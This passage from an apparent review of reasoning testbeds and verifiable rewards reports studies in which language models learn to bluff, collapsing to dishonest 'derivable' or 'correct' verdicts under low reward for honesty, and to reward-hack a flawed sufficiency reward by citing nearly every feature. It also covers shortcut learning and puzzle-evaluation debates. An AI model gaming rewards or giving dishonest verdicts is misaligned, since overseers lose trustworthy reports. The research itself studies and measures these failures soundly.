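Here *p* is an average that gives more weight to problems the model still answers inconsistently. The derivation assumes small updates and replaces the interactions between individual problems with averages, so it predicts the direction of a step but not how long a change will take.

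Bottman and Oblomkov measured *s* at 1.03 and *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ at 1.57 for a 3-billion-parameter model on problems with proofs two levels deep. With *c* close to 1 and *b* = 0.6, κ is about 2.7, so *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ would have to exceed 3.7 for the share of honest verdicts to rise from the first step. But the model soon becomes nearly certain about the derivable problems, and κ shrinks towards zero. In runs that started at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the share of honest verdicts accordingly fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%.

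The success rate *p* also rises, because the checker rewards only valid closures and the model gets better at writing them. In runs that started at a ratio of 0.95, *p* rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. A run that starts slightly below 1 can therefore recover if the model improves before it stops making attempts.

### The random-pay control

To test whether checking causes the recovery, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control they call the lottery. It gives a reward of *r* for the verdict "underivable" at random, with probability equal to the starting *p*, whether or not the closure is valid. The expected reward is initially the same as with checking, but writing better closures does not increase it. The table shows the share of held-out underivable problems that the model classified as underivable at the end of each run.

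| Proof depth | Starting *pr*/*b* | Runs with the checker | Runs with random pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| 2 | 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 20%, 47%, 36% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| 3 | 1.07 | 71%, 77% | – |

Below the threshold, every run with random rewards collapsed, but most runs rewarded by the checker did not. At 0.93, two runs that differed only in the order of their training data had very different results, so the threshold is better described as a narrow range in which chance affects the outcome.

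The checker also graded closures in the random-reward runs, although the reward ignored the result. The share of valid closures stayed near its starting level in those runs while attempts were still common, but it rose in every checked run. That rise could have come from attempting only easy problems, so the researchers checked the original model's results on the same problems. At a ratio of 0.95, closures late in training were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's. Easier problems accounted for about 1 point of that gain, and improvement on the same problems accounted for about 11.

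Before the depth-3 runs at 0.92 had finished, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded predictions from a simulation fitted to other runs. The simulation gave each of the three checked runs a 4% to 13% chance of recovering, and none recovered. This is a weak test, because at those odds all three would fail 66% to 88% of the time. The simulation also predicted that the checked runs would stay above the random-reward runs, and they did from step 60 onwards.

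The threshold suggests starting with a generous reward and cutting it once *p* has risen. The researchers first trained the depth-3 model with rewards only for valid certificates, which raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to the payoffs used in the 0.92 runs. Three runs ended with 78% to 82% honest verdicts, compared with 20% to 47% without the first phase. The first phase also made the model more certain about derivable problems, so the higher *p* may not be the only cause of the improvement.

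Bottman and Oblomkov describe the collapsed models as bluffing because the models still represent the truth. In the collapsed depth-2 models, a linear probe fitted before the training still ranked a random derivable problem above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. The activations therefore still contain information about derivability, but the probe doesn't show that the models use it.

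### Code and school mathematics

The code experiments use short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one deliberate bug. Saying "correct" always earns 0.3. Saying "buggy" earns *r* if the model also gives an input on which the function and a correct reference version behave differently. The table compares two models before and after training at several ratios of the two rewards.

| Starting *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs called buggy (Qwen2.5-Coder-3B) | Buggy programs called buggy (Phi-3.5-mini) | Correct programs called correct (Qwen2.5-Coder-3B) | Correct programs called correct (Phi-3.5-mini) |
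|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 65% | 80% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 49% | 97% | 94% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 66% | 79% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 87% | 45% | 52% |

At 1.25, both models first fell to 7% or below and were still recovering when training stopped. These results are consistent with a threshold of 1 but give only a rough estimate of it, and each setting was run only once.

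Raising the reward for the verdict "buggy" too far makes the models worse. At a ratio of 3, they classify about half of the correct programs as buggy. The theory predicts this because updates on buggy programs also shift the verdict on correct ones. From measurements before training, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that the decline should begin at a ratio of about 2.2. They also trained the Qwen model on buggy programs alone at a ratio of 1.25, which removes κ. The early dip disappeared, but within 30 steps the model classified every correct program as buggy.

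The third task is grade-school mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives the earlier scheme with *b* = λ and *r* = 1 + λ, so the threshold is λ = *p*/(1 − *p*). The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, which puts the threshold penalty at 2.34. In two runs with a penalty four times the threshold, the model ended up saying "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including all those it had previously solved in eight out of eight attempts. With a penalty 1.25 times the threshold, the model's accuracy improved quickly enough that it still answered 94% of problems. This task had no random-reward control.

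In the Horn, code and mathematics experiments, no run that started above 1 collapsed, which the researchers define as ending with 20% honest verdicts or fewer. The models have at most 3.8 billion parameters. The rule also depends on the form of GRPO, since the standard version divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation and the version used here doesn't. The researchers calculate that this division would move the depth-2 threshold from 1 to 0.77, but they did not train a model with it.

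### Rewards for citing the right reasons

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of a hidden measurement to explanations. Its problems come from access policies, ordered lists of rules that allow or block a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute the decision for every one. It can also find every minimal sufficient reason for a decision, meaning a set of features whose values settle the decision whatever the others are, and which would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

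The model explains a decision, and a program extracts the features it cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. If the only minimal reason has three features and a model cites all three and five others, recall is 1, precision is 3/8 and the harmonic mean is 0.55.

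This program is exact in a different way from checkers for arithmetic or Horn problems. It scores a set of features, not a chain of steps in which each line must follow from earlier ones, so an explanation could cite the right features and connect them wrongly without losing credit.

The researchers made seven flawed versions of the reward and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each for 150 steps. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher. The model's true reward started at 0.731.

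| Reward used in training | Flaw | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy extraction | misreads each feature 5%, 15% or 30% of the time | 0.043, 0.143, 0.308 | 0.821 (5%); 0.678, 0.648 (15%); 0.641 (30%) |
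| Coarse categories | can't tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | lacks one rule | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | a model extracts the features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency reward has an obvious loophole, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The model learned to cite nearly every feature. In one of the two runs, the flawed reward rose steadily to 0.940 on held-out problems while the true reward fell to 0.667.

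The outcome-only reward failed for a different reason. Nearly every response already had the right decision, so all the responses in a group often got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 training steps provided no learning signal. This reward had the worst selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency reward, so selection error alone doesn't determine how much harm a reward does.

The evidence that the sufficiency reward lowers true reward is stronger than the evidence for how much. In the original experiments, it lowered true reward by 0.218 compared with exact training. In ten runs on a second implementation, it lowered true reward every time, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference between the implementations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none explained it.

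### Requiring every step of the graph

An exact checker can also change what counts as success. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue ask whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it can already do. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths.

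Their program parses each solution into a graph and compares it with the problem's graph. A node is correct if the solution includes it, computes it from the same quantities and gets the same value. A solution is correct only if every required node and the final answer are correct.

This strictness matters because the main measure, pass@128, counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts succeeds. With answer-only grading, a model that can't solve a type of problem but guesses the answer 2% of the time would pass 92% of such problems. Guessing a whole graph correctly is far less likely, so a rise in the strict score is much better evidence of a new ability.

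Under this measure, reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations, though it made single attempts more reliable. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the model's original range, raised pass@128 even on problems of 15 to 20. The authors conclude that reinforcement learning extends ability only when the training problems are slightly too hard for the model. All the pass@*k* scores use the strict criterion, so they don't show how much answer-only grading would have changed this conclusion. The criterion can also reject a valid solution that combines different quantities from those in the stored graph.

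Zhang, Neubig and Yue then used the step check as part of the reward. One version weighted the final answer at 0.2 and the share of correct nodes at 0.8. Another rewarded the answer only if every node was correct. Adding the step check improved single-attempt scores by 4% to 5% on problems of 15 to 20 operations, and the authors say it reduces reward hacking. But the test score, like the training reward, depends on matching the stored graph, so it could rise even if the final answers got no better.

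### Checking proofs but not prose

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) applies exact checking to logic questions in ordinary language, which ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. For each question, the model writes one argument that the statement is true, one that it is false and one that the information is insufficient. The first two arguments include formal proofs, which the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects. Each argument gets its own reward in addition to a shared reward for the final answer and the format.

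Lean checks only the submitted proof, so the surrounding prose could contain a false step or describe a different argument and the proof would still pass. AI tools also translated the questions into Lean, so a proof can be valid for a mistranslated question. The argument for "unknown" has no formal proof, whereas in a Horn problem a closure can certify that a goal is underivable.

Little of the improvement in accuracy comes from the checked proofs in training. Translating the questions into Lean raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over six datasets from 80.70% to 90.00% before any reinforcement learning. Training on the shared reward raised it to 92.70%, but training on random rewards raised it to 91.94%, a difference of about 13 questions in 1,700. Using separate rewards for each argument added another point, for an accuracy of 93.67%. These rewards do affect what the model learns, because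 swapping the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments cut accuracy to 72.75%.

The full system reached 96.53% by also letting the model use Lean's error messages to repair its proofs when answering. Over the repair rounds, the share of proofs that Lean accepted rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. When no proof succeeds, the system uses the model's unverified verdict, so its correct answers don't always have a checked proof.

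## How a testbed can mislead about its own domain

Researchers can misinterpret a testbed's scores even when every label is exact. A model can score well by using a shortcut, a surface regularity that predicts the answer without the intended reasoning. It can also score badly because the task requires something besides reasoning, such as writing out hundreds of moves without an error.

### When counting the rules is enough

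Adding a rule to a Horn problem can make more facts derivable but never fewer. In randomly generated problems, the number of rules therefore tends to predict the answer.

Suppose there are three possible facts, a, b and c. Fact a is given, the goal is c, and each rule derives one fact from one other, so there are six possible rules. The goal is derivable if the problem contains `c :- a`, or both `b :- a` and `c :- b`. Counting every possible set of one to five rules gives:

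| Rules in the problem | Possible problems | Problems with a derivable goal | Share derivable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If a generator produces each number of rules equally often, a model that answers "derivable" whenever there are three or more rules, regardless of what the rules are, will be right 79% of the time.

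### Two ways of sampling the same problems

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* showed how badly such regularities can mislead. The researchers trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge whether the goal in a SimpleLogic problem is derivable, without having it write any steps. They generated the problems in two ways. Rule-priority sampling picks random facts and rules, then computes what follows from them. Label-priority sampling first decides which statements should be true, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every problem that SimpleLogic allows.

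| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Label-priority, with more alternative proofs | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

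Guessing would get about half the answers right. The rules of logic are the same in every row, so a model that had learned them would not fail when the sampling changed. A researcher who saw only the tests that matched the training data would wrongly conclude that BERT had learned to reason.

BERT failed because it didn't learn the right method in training, not because it was too small to represent it. When the researchers set its parameters by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of forward chaining, it solved every problem up to depth 10.

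A balanced version of the rule-priority data was built to test whether BERT was using the number of rules. In the original data, the goal was derivable in 50% of problems with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. In the balanced version, the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. At depth 6, the model trained on the original data scored 95.5% on the original problems and 88.3% on the balanced ones. The balanced problems seem to be slightly harder, because a model trained on them also did worse on them (94.4%) than on the original ones (97.0%). But that model's accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, compared with 7.2 for the model trained on the original data, which suggests that the latter relied partly on the number of rules.

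Training on the balanced data raised depth-6 accuracy on label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, so most of the gap remained. Other regularities probably account for much of it, but removing several at once requires generating many extra problems. If a share *p* of the problems with some property have derivable goals, only the remaining 1 − *p* can fill the underivable half of a balanced set, so the generator must produce at least 0.5/(1 − *p*) times as many problems as it keeps. For problems with 15 facts, *p* is 90.8% and the factor is 5.5. Also fixing the average rule length raises the factor to 20, and fixing the number of rules too raises it to 56.

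### Closing the gap between samplers

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) edit problems instead of discarding them, giving each problem a twin with the opposite answer and similar surface counts. In rule-priority data, this lowers the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. The combined correlation is near zero only because the edited problems have a correlation of −0.247, which offsets the positive correlation in the original problems. They acknowledge that a model that could tell edited problems from original ones could still exploit both correlations.

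Vompa and Tammet also control for depth by balancing the number of forward-chaining rounds. For an underivable goal, this is the number of rounds before nothing new follows. Earlier datasets balanced underivable goals by the depth of a backward search from the goal. Forward chaining on the problems with underivable goals tended to end after few rounds, so a shallow problem was more likely to have an underivable goal.

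Removing shortcuts didn't by itself make the models reason. An eight-layer model trained only to give answers scored 87.9% on rule-priority problems, its training distribution, and 56.8% on label-priority problems. With twins added to its training data, the model lost its shortcuts but learned almost nothing to replace them, scoring 55.7% on the first kind of problem and 58.2% on the second.

Two other changes made learning possible. The researchers trained the model to write out derivations as well as to answer directly, and they let each token in the problem draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. With both changes, the model's direct answers to label-priority problems were 81.0% correct, and adding twins raised this to 85.7%. Models with more layers did better, scoring 96.6% with 16 layers and 99.9% with 48, still without writing any steps.

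These scores are for problems of up to six rounds, the range used in training. On problems of 7 to 12 rounds, even the 128-layer model did better when it wrote its steps (98.3%) than when it didn't (93.2%). The task is also easier to read than SimpleLogic's English, because the input marks every token as a fact, a condition or a conclusion. The results do show that a model can train on one sampler and succeed on another.

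Success on a second sampler still doesn't prove that a model has learned the rules. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) defines exact learning as being correct on every valid input, which is equivalent to performing perfectly on the worst possible distribution. High scores on a few chosen distributions can't guarantee exact learning.

Vompa and Tammet therefore looked for forward chaining in the model's activations. A model that uses it should work out whether intermediate facts are provable, as well as the goal. Their probe has three steps:

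1. Find the rotation that best aligns the activations at one layer with those at the last layer.
2. Apply it to every token in the problem, and use the model's own output weights to score each token as "provable" or "unprovable".
3. Compare these scores with a logic solver's verdicts.

Only the rotation is fitted to data, so the probe can learn little of the logic itself. Its scores agreed more closely with the solver in models with more layers, as expected if those models came closer to forward chaining.

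The layer at which the answer appears complicates this. If each layer performs one round of forward chaining, a goal at depth 6 needs six layers. A model could instead merge pairs of rules into one. This can halve the length of a chain at every layer, so a goal at depth 6 would need only three. When each rule had one condition, the probe could read the eight-layer model's answer after about as many layers as merging would need. When each rule had three conditions, the answer took as many layers as forward chaining would need. Vompa and Tammet conclude that the model may not use a single algorithm. They also can't explain why the model needed 48 layers to match the accuracy of written reasoning on label-priority problems, when forward chaining needs only six.

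### Puzzles that measure more than reasoning

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported a failure whose meaning researchers still dispute. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and used simulators to check every move. Two of the puzzles caused most of the argument:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, this takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves.
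- **River Crossing:** take *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river in a boat that holds *k* people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

As the puzzles grew, the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini fell to zero. Near that point, the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

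Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replies that models may run out of room to write the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution about 82,000. The limit was 64,000. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the full solution takes fewer than 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models end their answers early to limit length, citing a response that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

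Output limits are not the main cause of the failures on Tower of Hanoi. A model's decision to stop early doesn't explain illegal moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move on eight-disk puzzles typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks.

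Accumulated slips are a better explanation for the sharp fall, because every extra disk doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to a constant error rate of 0.67% per move. The same rate would give these results at other sizes:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
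| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A model that is equally reliable on every move can still appear to collapse as the puzzle gets longer. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random slips by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, and it still collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks. Choosing tokens this way makes the output deterministic, but it doesn't remove the model's mistakes. Asking for a few moves at a time doesn't remove them either, and the model still has to get all 255 moves right.

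The same arithmetic weakens the paper's other finding that accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included a solution algorithm. Halving the error rate would move the collapse by only one disk, so the test could easily miss a real benefit from the algorithm. The researchers found the same pattern in Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. But they supplied a backtracking search for that puzzle, so the model had to explore dead ends instead of following a fixed list of steps.

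One result suggests more than a constant error rate. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. The shortest 12-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the 10-disk puzzle, so the early moves are no harder. If the difference holds over many attempts, the size of the puzzle affects how reliably the model writes the same moves.

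The original River Crossing experiments included puzzles that have no solution and counted every response to them as a failure. With a three-person boat, the puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs, so a model that correctly recognised this would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases. They point out that their models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

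Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. It easily solved the puzzles with a two-person boat, including the three-pair case, and it also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same steps for 197 crossings. The model struggled most with five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

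Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. They usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate. The program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times. Writing it shows that a model can state the procedure, while listing the moves tests whether it can carry the procedure out, and a model may be able to do one without the other.

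Shojaee and colleagues can still claim at most that leading models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a simple, well-known procedure for a few hundred moves, even with ample room to write them. Their critics' strongest argument is that a fall in accuracy to zero doesn't reveal a threshold in reasoning ability, since small repeated errors and impossible puzzles can both cause such a fall.

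Newer models still fail on some long tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 on a different synthetic task. Without tools, Sol solved all 10 problems at depth 15 and Opus solved 6, but each solved only 3 of 100 at depth 127. At depth 255, Sol solved one of 100 and Opus none. Every request at the two larger depths completed, so technical failures don't explain the drop. With code allowed, accuracy rose from 1% to 88%.

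These results don't establish a threshold either. If every level of depth carries the same risk of error, Opus's 60% at depth 15 predicts about 1% at depth 127, close to the observed 3%. Both models are also older than the leading models of December 2026.

### Checks a study can run

A second program, written separately from the puzzle's rules, can catch errors in a generator or executor. For River Crossing with six pairs, it would need to search at most 8,192 positions, since each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks. This search would be almost instant and would have shown that the puzzle has no solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses exhaustive search to verify the shortest solutions to the same four puzzles. Researchers can also choose tasks that avoid the problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic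 Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, with at most eight disks.

The code that runs the models needs checking too. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how models apply rules with exceptions, first reported that GPT-5.4 solved 7 of 11 problems at low reasoning effort. None of the study's saved scripts reproduced that result, and in a new run the model solved all 11. The paper withdrew the claim and named the test software as the most likely cause.

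Researchers can look for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on surface features alone, such as the number of rules, the number of facts and how often the goal appears. If the classifier beats guessing, the data needs balancing. The classifier should be able to combine features, because correlations that cancel overall, like those in Vompa and Tammet's data, can still help predict the label within parts of the dataset.

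Splitting problems into training and test sets at random can put the same graph in both, with different names or numbers. Grouping problems by structure and assigning each group to one set is safer. Researchers can also reserve whole kinds of structure for testing, such as deeper proofs or more heavily branched graphs. Testing on problems from a second sampler instead changes how often each structure and surface feature occurs. Researchers should report those scores separately, since averaging them with the others could hide a failure like BERT's.

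Malformed output should also be counted separately, as the results on long procedures showed. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses in the requested format, so their accuracy figures leave out the rest. A response may fail to give a solution because it breaks off, describes the pattern without listing the moves, or makes an illegal move, but only the illegal move is clearly a mistake in carrying out the procedure.

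Finally, a comparison is uninformative if the scores are all close to zero or all close to perfect. BERT trained on rule-priority problems scored 99.8% on label-priority problems at depths 0 and 1, so a study limited to shallow problems would have missed its failure. At the other extreme, Shojaee and colleagues used 25 samples per puzzle size, and a model that fails all 25 could have a true success rate of up to about 11%. Differences are easier to see at sizes where models succeed about half the time. Counting the correct moves before the first error also helps, because that count can improve even when no attempt reaches the end.

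## Whether the results carry over to open-ended reasoning

Even a testbed without shortcuts or impossible puzzles measures reasoning only on its own problems. Unlike most questions people ask a model, these problems state every premise, have rules that determine whether each step is correct, and often give the method.

### What changes outside a testbed

Suppose someone asks a model whether they can drive from Munich to Vienna and back on one tank of fuel. Answering takes only a little arithmetic, but the question differs from a generated problem in five ways. Each is a reason to doubt that a different conclusion from the earlier sections carries over.

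The question doesn't give the size of the tank or the car's fuel consumption, so the model has to assume them, and careful readers might disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. Without fixed premises, whether a step is unsupported depends on what the reader takes for granted, and so does any estimate of how often responses with right answers contain invalid steps.

Steps also have no fixed size. One model might do the whole fuel calculation in one line and another in five, so the results on length and error rates may not carry over. Suppose a derivation contains 100 small inferences and a model gets each one wrong 1% of the time. Its error rate per step is 1% if it writes one inference per step and about 5% if it writes five, although its chance of finishing without a mistake is 37% either way.

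In open-ended reasoning, a step can be more or less valid. Rounding the trip to 900 kilometres is harmless if the tank lasts for 1,200 but careless if it lasts for 890. Reference-value and own-value labels always agree on the first error in exact arithmetic, but locating that error in open-ended reasoning takes judgement. A grader trained on exact labels may also reject harmless approximations.

The model also needs background knowledge, in this case the distance, and it might recall the answer to a similar question. Testbeds prevent such recall by using invented names and random numbers, so a model that relies on its written steps in a testbed may still ignore them on questions whose answers it can recall.

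Finally, the model has to choose a method, such as calculating the fuel needed or comparing the distance with the manufacturer's stated range. Long procedures test how reliably a model carries out a method supplied in the prompt. A model that fails at 95 steps may still solve a real problem by finding a five-step method or writing a program, so its accuracy on procedures is a poor guide to what it can solve.

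### Three kinds of generalisation

A claim that testbed results generalise to open-ended reasoning can mean that testbed scores predict scores on open-ended tasks, that skills trained on the testbed transfer to those tasks, or that a mechanism found in the testbed also occurs in open-ended reasoning. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be true when the others are false.

| Claim | Evidence needed | A common rival explanation |
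|---|---|---|
| A score predicts another score | Results from many models on both tasks | Stronger models do better at everything |
| A trained skill transfers | One model's results on the other task before and after training on the testbed | Training taught the answer format |
| A mechanism recurs | Measurements or interventions inside the model on both tasks | Different processes look alike under the same measurement |

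### Predicting one score from another

*SYNCR* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for reasoning across several videos, directly tested whether its scores predict performance on real footage. Across 17 open-weight models, the rank correlations between benchmark scores and scores on two real-footage tasks were 0.86 and 0.92, and still 0.78 and 0.87 after accounting for model size. The paper cautions that a general skill at understanding video could produce the same correlations, so they don't show that the benchmark isolates reasoning across videos.

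A score can also predict some results and not others. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests whether models can learn how simulated environments behave. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.89 with a software engineering benchmark but only 0.26 with competition mathematics. The paper reports the higher figure as significant at the 5% level but not at its stricter 0.1% level, which a correlation that high would have met with ten or more models. The comparison therefore probably used fewer than ten, so the true correlation with mathematics could still be fairly strong.

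*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether scores on tests of common sense predict performance on related tasks beyond what general ability would predict, and finds that they do so unevenly.

Similar numbers from two tasks can mislead if the tasks measure difficulty differently. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured the depth at which a model's accuracy falls to 50%. On synthetic puzzles that require reordering a list by swapping neighbouring items, this depth was between 19 and 31 for twelve models. On real tasks in software repair, web navigation and database queries, it was between 19 and 26 for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers present this as generalisation beyond synthetic benchmarks.

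Guo and colleagues' comparison between puzzles and real tasks is weak because they chose real tasks that resemble the puzzles. A software bug, for example, qualified only if fixing it meant tracking at least three variables across at least two files, with no randomness. The units also differ, since a puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and a swap is not equivalent to a click on a web page or a join in a database query. Their theory is also limited to tasks in which any deviation from one exact state is a failure, so it does not cover open-ended writing or problems where an approximate answer has value.

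### Training on synthetic problems

The evidence for transfer is stronger when researchers train a model on synthetic problems and test it on real ones. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on problems from four generators, including GSM-Infinite and one that produces puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. They used reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. The models improved on all five sets of test questions, which require combining facts from several passages.

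The table compares this training with supervised training, in which models imitate correct solution traces. Both used GSM-Infinite problems. HotpotQA contains questions based on Wikipedia, and its F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer.

| Model | Training | GSM-Infinite accuracy | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4% | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Imitating traces | 77.4% | 40.0 |
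| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Imitating traces | 77.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 66.6 |

The smaller model learned the synthetic task better by imitating traces than through reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning improved its HotpotQA score almost three times as much. A high score on the testbed therefore doesn't guarantee transfer.

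Kabra and colleagues also trained models with a reward for the answer format alone. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's HotpotQA score from 2 to 43, so better formatting could explain much of that model's apparent transfer. The smaller Qwen3 model rose only from 36 to 38, and the larger one from 59 to 64. Kabra and colleagues say that format training didn't help either Qwen3 model. The larger one's rise could be due to chance, but it is more than half of that model's gain from GSM-Infinite.

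Some evidence suggests that the models' reasoning improved as well as their answers. Two of the test sets supply the correct intermediate answers, and these appeared in the models' traces more often as training went on. But finding an intermediate answer in the text of a trace doesn't show that the model derived it validly. The test passages also contain everything needed to answer, so the experiment covers transfer to natural language but not to problems with missing or disputed premises.

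Other training experiments have had mixed results. *ReSyn* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on generated tasks with program-based verifiers improved a 7-billion-parameter model on general reasoning tests, grade-school mathematics and competition problems. By contrast, *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment* (2025) found a negative correlation (−0.336) between performance on synthetic graph problems and average performance on real tasks.

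### Step graders trained on formal problems

A process reward model trained on exact labels could be useful on ordinary text even if its training problems are artificial. Chi and Wang tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on their planted-error traces, which come from symbolic logic, and evaluating it on the mathematics solutions in ProcessBench.

| Training traces | Grade-school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
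|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 18.0 | 10.3 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 21.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 16.0 | 19.2 |

More traces raised the average to 19.2, which is still low. Graders trained on labeled mathematics solutions averaged between 40.1 and 56.5 on the same benchmark, though they started from a different model and had far more training examples.

The untrained model's score of 4.1 may understate its ability. ProcessBench's F1, like the balanced F1 described earlier, is 0 for a grader that never finds an error, even if it scores flawed steps slightly lower than sound ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a better cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" rather than a better ability to tell flawed steps from sound ones.

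Chi and Wang also used their graders to choose among eight candidate answers to each question in seven logic and language benchmarks. The average score rose from 52.8% to 59.1% with the Llama grader and from 56.7% to 61.5% with one based on Qwen-2.5-7B. Other graders trained on mathematics reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so training on logic traces had only a small advantage over training on mathematics, even for logic and language questions.

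Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, introduced FOVER, a method that labels the errors models make themselves instead of planting errors. Two language models write formal solutions, and existing verification programs label each step. The solver Z3 labeled 20,000 steps from logic problems, and the proof assistant Isabelle labeled 20,000 steps from formal proofs about grade-school word problems.

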